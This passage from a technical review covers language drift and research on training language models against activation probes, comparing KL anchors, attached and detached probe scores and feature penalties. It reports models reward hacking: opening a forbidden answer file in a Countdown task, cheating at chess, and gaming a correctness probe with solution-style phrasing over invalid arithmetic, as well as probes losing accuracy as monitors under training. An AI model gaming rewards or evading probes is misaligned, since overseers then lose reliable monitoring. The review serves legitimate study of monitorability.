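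The language-model term scores the English without using the French source. If it is trained on captions, it can discourage "punk", which is rare in captions, but it can't prevent two common words from trading places. Suppose the sender swaps "dog" and "child" everywhere and the receiver learns to swap them back. The reward stays the same, and so does the language-model score if captions mention dogs and children equally often and in similar sentences. But if the original sender gave "child" a probability of 98% and "dog" 1% for the French "enfant", a term using those probabilities would penalize each swap by about 4.6 nats.

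A KL penalty has the same weakness if its reference is a language model that isn't given the source text. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried such a penalty in the translation game, and both the English and the German came out worse than with no anchor. They blamed the part of the penalty that rewards randomness. This penalty is lowest when the sender ignores the French and writes random captions. If the reference were the original sender, the penalty would be lowest when the sender translates exactly as before.

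Even fluent, accurate sentences can acquire private meanings. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could identify it. In one version, the speaker could only choose from captions people had written for the right picture. When training changed only how the speaker chose a caption and how the listener interpreted it, human listeners succeeded 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also changed how both models processed images, the trained listener rose to 96% and humans fell to 88%. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the trained listener still picked the right one.

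No measure of fluency or accuracy would detect this, because the captions are good English. Lazaridou and colleagues detected it by comparing the trained listener with people. They also found that a listener kept fixed during training predicted human success well. Using this fixed listener for the reward raised human success from 69% to 75% for a speaker trained with a KL penalty, although another speaker did slightly worse.

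### Continuing the original task

The counterpart of a pretraining mix in this game is to keep training the sender on correct French-English pairs. Unlike the language-model term, this ties each English sentence to its source. Lu and colleagues tested it at three weights in their own version of the game, in which the reward alone cut English BLEU from 29.4 to 14.5:

| Weight on French-English pairs | French to English | French to German |
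|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |

At a weight of 1, the supervised loss preserved the English without lowering the German score. But each row gives the scores at the point in training when the German score was highest, so it doesn't show what happened later.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) followed the training for longer in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, and found that the English held up for about 150,000 updates and then suddenly collapsed. A larger weight on the supervised loss delayed the collapse and lowered the German score, but didn't prevent the collapse. The gradients from the reward and the supervised loss were roughly perpendicular early on, but began to point in opposite directions at about the time the English collapsed. Lu and colleagues suspect that the cause was a mismatch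 between the TED talks used for the supervised loss and the captions used in the game, but they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

This is direct evidence that a predictive anchor can delay drift without limiting it. It also complicates testing for drift by training longer, because the English seemed stable for a long time before it drifted.

Seeded iterated learning, the method in the first of these papers, tries to filter out drift after it occurs. In the translation game, each round goes as follows:

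1. Copy the current sender and receiver, and train the copies on the reward for 4,000 updates.
2. Have the copied sender translate French captions into English.
3. Train the original sender on these translations for only 200 updates.
4. Train the original receiver on the original sender's new English for 300 updates.

The short imitation stage is meant to pass on regular patterns of English but not irregular new ones. Lu and colleagues reported an English score of 29.4, the same as before the game, and a German score of 28.3. When they stopped the rounds and continued ordinary reward training, the English score immediately began to fall, so the method protected the English only while it was running.

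### A reproduction with less drift

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues repeated the translation game in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022) and found much less drift. When they trained with the reward alone, English BLEU fell by 2.6 points, from 32.6 to 30.0, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported a fall of 14.8. German BLEU rose from 18.0 to 30.3. The 2022 models had better initial training, and the two groups calculated BLEU differently. But Noukhovitch and colleagues think the main reason for the smaller fall is that earlier groups kept training after the German score had stopped improving, which added drift without much benefit.

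One attempt to reproduce the success of seeded iterated learning failed, despite months of work with the method's inventors. In those runs, the method produced worse English and worse German than training on the reward alone. The original result is therefore weak support for the method.

Their own anchor was a KL penalty toward a moving average of the sender's weights. This penalty compares the two senders' English for the same French sentence, so it does depend on the source. After 40,000 updates, the English score was still 32.6 and the German score was 29.8. However, like any reference that follows the model, the average should only slow the drift over a longer run, not stop it. None of these runs was long enough to test this, or to reach the point where continued supervised training had collapsed.

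Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, introduced a year later, uses a moving average without adding it to the loss. At regular intervals, it replaces the model with the moving average of its weights, then sets the average back to the initial model. They compared it with other anchors in a version of the game with transformers:

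| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Reward alone | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| With an English language model | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| With French-English pairs | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

The language-model row uses what the paper calls a KL penalty, but its reference model was trained only on English. French-English pairs preserved 4.4 more points of the English score and lowered the German score by 1 point. This supports the idea that the source matters, though the comparison isn't clean because the two terms had different strengths.

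Elastic Reset did best overall, but its score depends partly on how recently the model had been reset. The run lasted 50,000 updates with resets every 23,000, so the final measurement came 4,000 updates after a reset. It is also unclear how closely the resets tie the model to its starting point. Each reset restores a moving average of the model's weights. With the stated decay of 0.99 per update, the initial model's share of that average is negligible after a few thousand updates, so the average should reflect mostly recent weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues saw slightly more drift after the second reset than after the first.

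Elastic Reset also worked on a larger model, LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained to answer technical questions. Both the ordinary reinforcement learning run and the Elastic Reset run used a KL penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of programming problems the model solved on the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset, the share stayed at 11.0% and the reward rose slightly more.

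### One word, several tasks

A word's meaning may also be harder to change if several tasks depend on it. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved this for a small game with two messages, "push red" and "push blue". An instructor sees a shape and sends a message, and an executor pushes a button. Let $I$ be the probability that the instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and $E$ the probability that the executor obeys. If red is the right button for a triangle and blue for a square, gradient ascent on the reward gives

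$$\frac{\mathrm{d}I}{\mathrm{d}t} = E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{d}E}{\mathrm{d}t} = I - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose $E$ starts at 0.6, so the executor usually obeys, but $I$ starts at 0.3. The executor earns more by doing the opposite of what the message says, and $E$ falls to zero. The pair then wins every time with the meanings reversed.

Suppose a second instructor, whose game has the correct buttons swapped, uses the same executor. The executor then follows $\mathrm{d}E/\mathrm{d}t = I_1 - I_2$, where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two instructors' probabilities. The instructors start out identical, so their effects on the executor cancel. Because the executor usually obeys, $I_1$ rises and $I_2$ falls, and $E$ then rises to 1. The messages keep their meanings without any reference model or predictive loss.

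In a more realistic strategy game, sharing the executor reduced drift but didn't eliminate it. Jacob and colleagues first trained an instructor and an executor on human play, then trained them further to win. The instructor could choose only among 500 commands written by people, so only the meaning of the commands could drift. They measured how often the executor built a different unit from the one named, and added up the error rates across unit types. The total was 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three. "Swordman" drifted most toward "spearman", because spearmen were slightly stronger and misreading the command helped win games.

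When paired with the original instructor, the executor trained on three versions won 60.7% of games and the one trained on a single version won 48.4%. But the first had played three times as many games in total. With three times as much training, the single-version executor reached 59.2%, so much of the difference may come from the extra training.

### Drift in reasoning models

Later work on large language models kept two of these ideas, the KL penalty and continued training on the original data, and InstructGPT combined them. Language drift has become a concern again in reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. They prove that such a reward sets no upper limit on how far the model's text can diverge from human language,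 because the chain of thought can change without lowering the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on written-out solutions does set a limit, because its loss also scores the chain of thought.

They also prove that limiting this divergence always limits the highest achievable reward, but the proof doesn't show that better performance requires less readable reasoning. To get the maximum reward, a model must put all its probability on the most likely answer, and that alone makes their measure of divergence infinite. As Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, this can happen without any change to the chain of thought.

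Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They gave other models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, the chains were harder to follow after reinforcement learning, even at similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and gained about two thirds of its improvement by learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, but one dataset and three small models are limited evidence for this.

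### From words to activations

The hidden activation that a probe reads is similar to the English message in the translation game, where the earlier layers are the sender and the later layers are the receiver. The reward in that game was also a predictive loss, since it measured how well the sender and receiver together predicted German text. Prediction improved while the English got worse because the two could change together. Earlier and later layers can also change together under a pretraining mix, but the risk of drift is probably smaller. The translation models started out poor at captions and had a lot to learn, whereas a language model already predicts its pretraining text well and gains little by reorganising itself.

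French-English pairs protected the message better because they specify the correct English for each French sentence. Next-token prediction doesn't specify a correct activation for each text. The closest equivalent to the pairs is to run the base model on a set of texts and penalize the trained model for producing different activations on the same texts. A penalty that only kept activations within their usual range would be more like the language-model term. Honest and dishonest answers could swap activations without being penalized, because every activation would still be within that range.

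A probe reward also differs from these games in ways that could make drift worse. The sender wasn't rewarded for calling a child a punk, but an attached honesty score directly rewards changes in the activations. Activations can also move a little at every update without any single change standing out, whereas words are discrete, so replacing one with another is easy to see.

The 2022 reproduction also tested whether the receiver could still translate ordinary English, using captions written by people. The receiver translated these well after every kind of training, even when the sender's English had drifted. It had learned the sender's new usage without forgetting the old one. A probe could similarly keep working on text written by people while giving wrong results on the trained model's own answers.

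## Experiments that train on a concept readout under a KL anchor

In 2026, two groups rewarded language models for changes in their activations, which none of the language drift experiments had done. They trained the models on a probe's score while a KL penalty kept predictions on ordinary text close to the base model's. The models kept their general abilities. When gradients flowed through the probe's score, the original probe failed, but a new probe fitted to the trained model worked almost as well as the original had before training.

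### Training against a probe

Libon and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers had not trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the activation direction behind refusals. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B. Their probe score $z$ is high for harmful or dishonest text, the reverse of the honesty score in the running example. The loss was

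$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

$T$ is the set of tokens in the answers the model has just generated, and $K$ is the number of probes, either 1 or 16. With one probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. Gradients flow through the score, so training can lower this loss by changing the activations on a given text.

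The KL term uses different text. At each update, the researchers drew 16 answers to harmless instructions from a fixed pool and compared the two models' next-token probabilities on them. The answers came from a public dataset in the harmfulness experiments and from the base model in the honesty experiments. The researchers set $\beta$ to 16 for Mistral and Qwen and to 4 for Llama, and trained for only 50 updates on harmfulness and 30 on honesty.

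They froze the probe in some runs and refitted it after every update in others. To refit it, they ran the original labelled texts through the changed model and continued fitting the probe from its current weights, so refitting needs no new labels.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their score on StrongREJECT, an automated grade from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request, never fell below 0.40. The probe's scores had dropped for both harmful and harmless answers, until the harmful ones were on the harmless side of the boundary. The two groups were still separable. A shift common to both groups makes a fixed cut-off useless but doesn't affect AUROC.

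With refitted probes, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 using one linear probe and to 0.75 using 16. The score is based on 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Qwen's average on tests of knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same, partly because Libon and colleagues picked the most honest checkpoint among those that kept at least 95% of the base model's average.

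The harmfulness runs produced strange or incoherent answers, a problem the honesty runs didn't have. The trained models almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of them explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text, especially from Mistral. This may be because neither part of the loss specifies what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

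After training, linear probes fitted from scratch detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two base models. The range was the same after training against frozen probes, which had left the models much more harmful. A high AUROC from a refitted probe therefore shows that the concept is still linearly readable, but is not evidence that training changed the behaviour. For dishonesty, the AUROC also depends on the test texts. Refitted probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 on texts that resembled the ones used to fit them, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, where the base model's probe had reached 0.73.

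### What happened to the original probe

Refitted probes can't show whether the original probe still works. Fel and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, reran the harmfulness experiment with the same models, data and KL term. They tested the original probe at each checkpoint on the same 1,000 held-out answers.

With an attached score, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. Refitting the training probe improved behaviour, but the original probe's AUROC fell this far whether the training probe was refitted or frozen. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

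They then used the same probe's score as a detached reward, with the same KL term, and the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. Since the probe and the anchor were the same, the gradient through the score likely caused the difference. A further test supports this. They started with a loss that affected the model only through its token probabilities, then added the attached loss of a fixed probe. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.82 without the added loss and 0.67 with it. On Llama, the two figures were 0.84 and 0.74.

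For the main comparison, they tried many settings of each method and chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the base model's benchmark average and answered at least 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words. Their preferred reward was a detached score along the difference between the average activations on harmful and safe answers. They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A separate model picked the better answer in each pair from the text alone.

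| Training | Harmfulness (Mistral) | Safe prompts answered (Mistral) | Original probe's AUROC (Mistral) | Original probe's AUROC (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DPO with a text judge | 0.25 | 92% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Attached probe score | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Detached score, current model | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Detached score, frozen reader | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.85 |

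Training with the detached scores reduced harm the most and kept the probe working, but the models refused more harmless questions. The two detached rows are nearly identical, so over 50 updates it made little difference whether the activations came from the model in training or from a frozen copy.

Longer training made the damage from an attached score worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, well below chance. By the earlier bell-curve formula, the gap between the two groups' average scores was roughly 1.6 standard deviations at the start, 0.3 to 0.5 after 50 updates and −0.7 after 400. The drift had slowed, but the gap changed about as much over the last 350 updates as over the first 50. If the KL term set a limit on the drift, that limit was well past the point where the probe failed.

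The figure of 0.30 may not describe all text, because in the long attached run the researchers tracked the original probe only on the tokens they kept in training. Training through the probe had the side effect of making activations longer, and they excluded any token whose activation was more than twice the usual length. Most of their settings also had only one training run.

After the 400 updates, refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the layer. Nonlinear probes did only 0.02 to 0.04 better, with a similar gain in a control run that had no penalty on harm, so a new linear probe recovered nearly all the available information. Reusing an old probe from another layer would have helped less, because the original probes had lost accuracy from about the sixth layer upward, even though training used only layer 19.

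The original probe stayed accurate much longer when training used a detached score from a frozen reader, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama. But by then the models answered harmful requests with long moralising passages or chains of refusals, which scored as harmless.

### Rotation without failure

In the frozen-reader runs on Mistral, the harmfulness direction that Fel and colleagues tracked rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC only fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Both can happen because the tracked direction is the difference $\delta$ between the average activations on harmful and safe texts, while the probe has its own direction $w$, which stays fixed. The gap between the two groups' average scores is $w \cdot \delta$, so only the part of $\delta$ that lies along $w$ affects it.

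For example, let $w = (1, 0)$ and suppose that $\delta$ starts as $(2, 0)$, a gap of 2. If training changes $\delta$ to $(2, 2.4)$, it has rotated by 50 degrees, but the gap is still 2. The texts now differ in an additional direction that the probe ignores. If training instead turns $\delta$ by 50 degrees without making it longer, it becomes $(1.29, 1.53)$ and the gap shrinks to 1.29. The angle is the same in both cases. (The spread of the scores along $w$ matters too, but it also doesn't depend on the angle of $\delta$.)

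In the second case, under the same assumptions as in the earlier 35-degree example, a rotation of 50 degrees should lower an AUROC of 0.87 to roughly 0.77, but the probe's AUROC in the detached run was still 0.84. With attached scores, the direction rotated by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 on Llama, which predicts an AUROC of roughly 0.70 to 0.73, but the measured range was 0.58 to 0.64. The prediction based on the angle was therefore too low for the detached run and too high for the attached ones. This makes sense because the attached loss pushes activations along $w$ itself, while a detached reward does not specifically push them in that direction.

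*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also found that old probes held up better than the angle predicts, although nobody had trained those models on a probe. In the models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning text, the rotation of 30 to 35 degrees should have left an old probe with 82% to 86% of the available separation between harmful and safe prompts, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

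The rotation was also largely unrelated to harm. The same study built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most rotated by similar amounts. Further training seems to rotate many directions at once. The study excluded models trained only with reinforcement learning because their activations had barely moved. The available checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their base models.

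Even when AUROC was preserved, the old cut-off could become less reliable after fine-tuning. On the base models, the probes wrongly flagged up to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. With the same cut-off, they flagged up to 68% on the fine-tuned models. A developer who keeps an old probe as a monitor should at least recalibrate the cut-off.

Angles between fitted probes are even weaker evidence that a concept has moved than angles between averages. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes to different samples of activations from one unchanged model. All ten detected toxicity, but the average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. With thousands of dimensions, many directions separate the same two groups. So the turn of up to about 90 degrees in Libon and colleagues' refitted probes during training doesn't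 by itself show that the concept moved that far.

### A cheating task

Fel and colleagues also compared attached and detached scores in a task with its own reward. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in the game Countdown. The prompt gave an interval containing the target. A second file contained the exact answer, but the instructions told the model not to open it. The reward was $0.8 + 0.2/n$ for a solution on the $n$th attempt and zero for failure, so opening the file was an easy way to score well. The model could also earn full reward honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

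With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on a probe for forbidden file access. They took each attempt's highest score at any token and compared it with the scores of 31 other attempts at the same problem. They used an attached score, a detached score and a score from a frozen reader. The frozen reader was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own direction, rather than a copy of the model in training.

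All three versions nearly eliminated the cheating, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98% of attempts. On a fixed set of the base model's attempts, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates with the attached score. With the other two methods, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A refitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case.

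Balanced accuracy uses a fixed cut-off, so it can fall simply because all the scores shift. These figures therefore don't measure how much of the ranking was lost, and they aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs for harmfulness. The probe's direction did rotate more with the attached score, by about 58 degrees on average, compared with 41 to 49 degrees with the other methods.

The trained models also cheated less in a chess task they had not seen in training. The base model opened a forbidden file that contained the best move in 30% of episodes, while the models trained with any of the three scores did so in at most 0.4%. The model trained with the frozen reader solved 71% of puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for the models trained on scores from their own activations.

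The description of the Countdown training doesn't mention a KL term, but GRPO, which the run used, often includes one, so this run may still have had one. If it didn't, the original probe stayed fairly accurate through 150 updates without any predictive anchor when the score was detached. That would suggest that detaching the score accounts for most of the probe's continued accuracy.

### What the KL term contributed

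None of the harmfulness results comes from an attached run without the KL term, so the anchor's contribution to preserving the probe is unmeasured. Without the anchor, the probe might have failed after 10 updates instead of 50, or it might have failed at the same time. The control run without a penalty on harm kept an AUROC of 0.87, but this is weak evidence about the anchor's effect. The KL loss is zero when training starts, so if the control trained on that loss alone, training would have changed the model very little.

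The closest thing to a test is a sweep of the other coefficient, the weight on the attached probe loss. Fel and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama, and varied that weight from 0.1 to 8 for Mistral and from 0.25 to 8 for Llama. Libon and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels out the overall scale of the loss, so mainly the ratio of the two weights matters. Assuming the rerun by Fel and colleagues also used AdamW, the sweep is roughly equivalent to keeping the probe loss at its usual weight and varying $\beta$ from 160 to 2 on Mistral and from 16 to 0.5 on Llama.

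In all of these runs, the original probe's AUROC ended between 0.52 and 0.74, so no ratio in the range kept it near 0.87. This is decent evidence that a somewhat larger KL coefficient wouldn't have preserved the probe's AUROC, and it fits the idea that the penalty barely changes when the model changes in ways that lower the score. A much larger coefficient might still work, but on Mistral the weaker probe losses already left harmfulness between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.01 for the detached rewards.

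Changing the KL coefficient can greatly change a model's behaviour. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied it in reinforcement learning with a reward model based on a lie detector's labels. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the model lied very little at the highest coefficients and more as the penalty weakened. When the detector caught about 90%, the coefficient had much less effect. This comparison measures how often the model lied, not whether a probe's readout drifted.

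In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown arithmetic, without the file to cheat from and with a KL coefficient too small to matter. They fitted a probe to the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, and it predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct. They used the probe's estimate as the entire reward. The activations came from a copy of the model that they reloaded every round, so no gradient flowed through the score, but the model supplying the activations kept changing.

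Over 100 updates, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier checkpoint, the share of correct answers fell from 30% to 17%. The model in that run learned to write in the style of a correct solution, putting phrases like "step by step" in front of invalid arithmetic. This style had correlated with correctness in the original model's answers, and the probe had apparently learned that correlation.

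They used a KL coefficient of 0.001. With a reward between 0 and 1, the odds of one answer against another can grow by a factor of up to $e^{1000}$ at the optimum, so the penalty imposes practically no constraint. At the end of the first run, the reported divergence was 0.37. If this is the quantity they penalized, the penalty was about 0.0004, while the probe score had risen by 0.54. The collapse is therefore almost no evidence of what a KL penalty of a useful size would do. It also isn't clear evidence of readout drift, because the model's answers changed and they didn't report the probe's accuracy on a fixed set of texts after this training.

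Accuracy didn't collapse when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check on the arithmetic. This method works for arithmetic, but a developer who could check honesty exactly wouldn't need the probe.

### Harmful text outside the anchor

The KL term in the harmfulness experiments covered only harmless exchanges, so it didn't penalise changes in how the model predicts harmful text unless they also affected the harmless answers. A larger coefficient can't fix this. Leaving out harmful text makes sense for the behaviour, since the researchers wanted the model to stop writing it. But it is a problem for the probe, because a model presumably makes little use of the difference between harmful and safe content while it explains how to bake bread. Its activations could therefore move a long way along that difference without worsening its predictions about bread.

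The models' behaviour shows signs of the same gap. After the long runs with the frozen reader, Mistral answered only 40% of the safe XSTest prompts, such as how to kill a Python process, and Llama answered 58%. The KL pool contained ordinary instructions, probably few of which sounded dangerous, so the anchor did little to keep the models answering harmless prompts that did.

Wehner and Fritz applied the predictive loss to text that did contain the concept. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on toxic internet comments with ordinary next-token loss and added an attached penalty equal to the probe's toxicity score for the activations. Representing toxicity helps a model predict toxic comments, so this loss should protect the representation better than a KL term on harmless text does.

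The original probe's AUROC was 0.94 after this training, compared with 0.97 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. A refitted probe reached 0.97. The drop is much smaller than the one in the harmfulness experiments, which fits the idea that an anchor works better when its text contains the concept. But the pressure on the probe was also much weaker, which may be the main reason it stayed accurate. The penalty could never exceed 1, while the next-token loss was about 3.5 nats per token, and the share of toxic answers fell only from 38% to 35%. There was one run per setting, and none without the next-token loss.

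The other method used the probe's detached score with DPO. The model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the ones the probe scored least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected answers. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.98. When a text classifier scored the replies instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but the AUROC of probes not used in training dropped to 0.87, and newly fitted probes reached only 0.77.

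Both versions had the same KL setting, so the anchor doesn't explain the difference. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by the probe's score creates an incentive to preserve what the probe detects. Another possible explanation is that few toxic replies were left after training. If the AUROCs were computed on the trained models' own replies, as seems likely, each one depends on a small number of toxic examples. Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy.

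Adding harmful text to the KL pool might help, but a penalty on the model's own answers to harmful requests would also preserve its willingness to give them. As with lies in a pretraining mix, a developer could apply the penalty only to the text that follows the harmful part, such as the police response to a threat quoted in a news report. To find out whether this helps, the developer would compare attached runs with no KL term, with a KL term on harmless text only, and with a KL term on both harmless and harmful text, and test the original probe on the same held-out answers in each run.

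## Anchoring hidden states, features and weights directly

In the probe-reward experiments, the KL term left activations free to change in ways that barely affected predictions on harmless text. A developer can close that gap by penalizing changes inside the network. Such a penalty can keep a readout stable even in directions that a predictive loss does not constrain, but later layers may stop using the information it preserves.

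### Distance between activations

The simplest penalty runs the trained model and a frozen copy of the base model on the same texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and compares their activations at the probe's layer:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|h_\theta(x_i) - h_0(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

Suppose an attached score pushes the activation on a lie along $w$ with strength $\alpha$. The shift settles at $\alpha w/\lambda$, and the lie's score rises by $\alpha\|w\|^2/\lambda$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $w$ had length 1 and the lie started 2 points below a comparable honest answer. With $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, the lie's score rises by only 1 point, so the probe still ranks the two answers correctly. Under the predictive loss with the same weights, the score could rise by 36 points. Squared distance has the same curvature in every direction, so the activation has no flat direction to drift along.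 Later layers also can't cancel the penalty by compensating for the shift.

The limit applies only to the texts used to compute the penalty. These can include the model's own answers, but the frozen copy must then be run on them too, which takes an extra forward pass. A bigger problem is that the penalty discourages every change to the hidden states at that layer, including changes the model needs to learn the intended behaviour. A narrower version penalizes only the squared change in the probe's score, $\big(w\cdot(h_\theta - h_0)\big)^2$, so the hidden states can still change in any direction that doesn't affect the score.

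### Feature penalties before 2025

Researchers first used penalties of this kind for other purposes. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted game-playing agents to stay able to learn. In games with rare rewards, the agents' features sometimes collapsed until the network could hardly tell one screen from another. Their method, initial feature regularisation, adds $k$ extra linear outputs $g_i$ to the last hidden layer and minimises

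$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - c\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the untrained network and $c$ is a constant. They used ten outputs and $c = 100$, so the loss amplifies some of the initial features as well as preserving them. If the weights of the extra outputs train along with the rest, the features can also move, provided that some linear function still recovers the old values. That protects a refitted readout more than an original one.

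The method improved average results across 57 Atari games, with the largest gains in games where the agent had performed far below human level. It slowed learning in some others, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this slowdown and sometimes removed it, presumably because a wider layer has room for both old and new features.

These agents learned to estimate future reward instead of following a policy gradient. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that the penalty can be added to any reinforcement learning loss, so in principle it can be used with policy gradients too. But the two 2026 studies described below, which apply internal or single-concept penalties to language models, both use supervised fine-tuning.

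Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, used squared distance between activations to prevent what they call concept forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on one image classification task and tested it on others. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with its encodings of the class names. These encodings work like an original readout, while a linear probe fitted after fine-tuning is a refitted readout. Mukhoti and colleagues measured forgetting with the refitted probe because fine-tuning the image half of CLIP can break its match with the text half even if the classes remain separable.

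They compared their feature penalty with a penalty on the squared distance between the new and old weights. The table gives the average change in refitted-probe accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuned on | No anchor | Weight distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
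| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |

Across ten tasks, the feature penalty lowered accuracy on the new task by at most about 0.7 points, while the weight penalty lowered it by as much as 3.5. The feature penalty let the weights move further but kept the activations closer to their old values. It had to cover several layers, because applying it only to the last one had little effect. The penalty used only images from the new task, but activations on other image sets also stayed close to their old values. That is encouraging for a penalty computed on a limited set of texts, but nothing in these experiments rewarded the model for moving a concept.

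### Weighting each weight by its importance

Plain weight distance treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), charges more for moving the weights that mattered to an earlier task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ measures the curvature of the earlier task's loss when only weight $i$ changes. If the earlier task is next-token prediction, the penalty approximates a predictive loss near the base model and needs no pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

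The approximation drops the interactions between weights, which helps limit compensated re-encoding. In the earlier two-weight network, where the activation is $u$ and the output is $uv$, a predictive loss let $u$ grow without limit while $v$ shrank to match. Both weights have an importance of 1 at the start, so elastic weight consolidation penalizes each change separately. With the earlier values, $u$ settles at 2 and $v$ stays at 1. The full Fisher matrix includes the interactions, so it would again leave the compensated change unpenalized.

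A weight that the earlier task doesn't need still has an importance of zero, so it can change without penalty. Huang and colleagues rebuilt a network's representations by changing its weights by only 1.3%, so a weight penalty would have to keep the weights very close to their original values for a probe to keep working.

*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the method as suitable for reinforcement learning but leaves open whether it applies more broadly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Using altered images of handwritten digits, they confirmed that the method reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

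### Blocking selected features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) anchors only 20 of a language model's features to try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad financial advice, also starts to behave badly elsewhere. After such fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated prompts, up from 0%.

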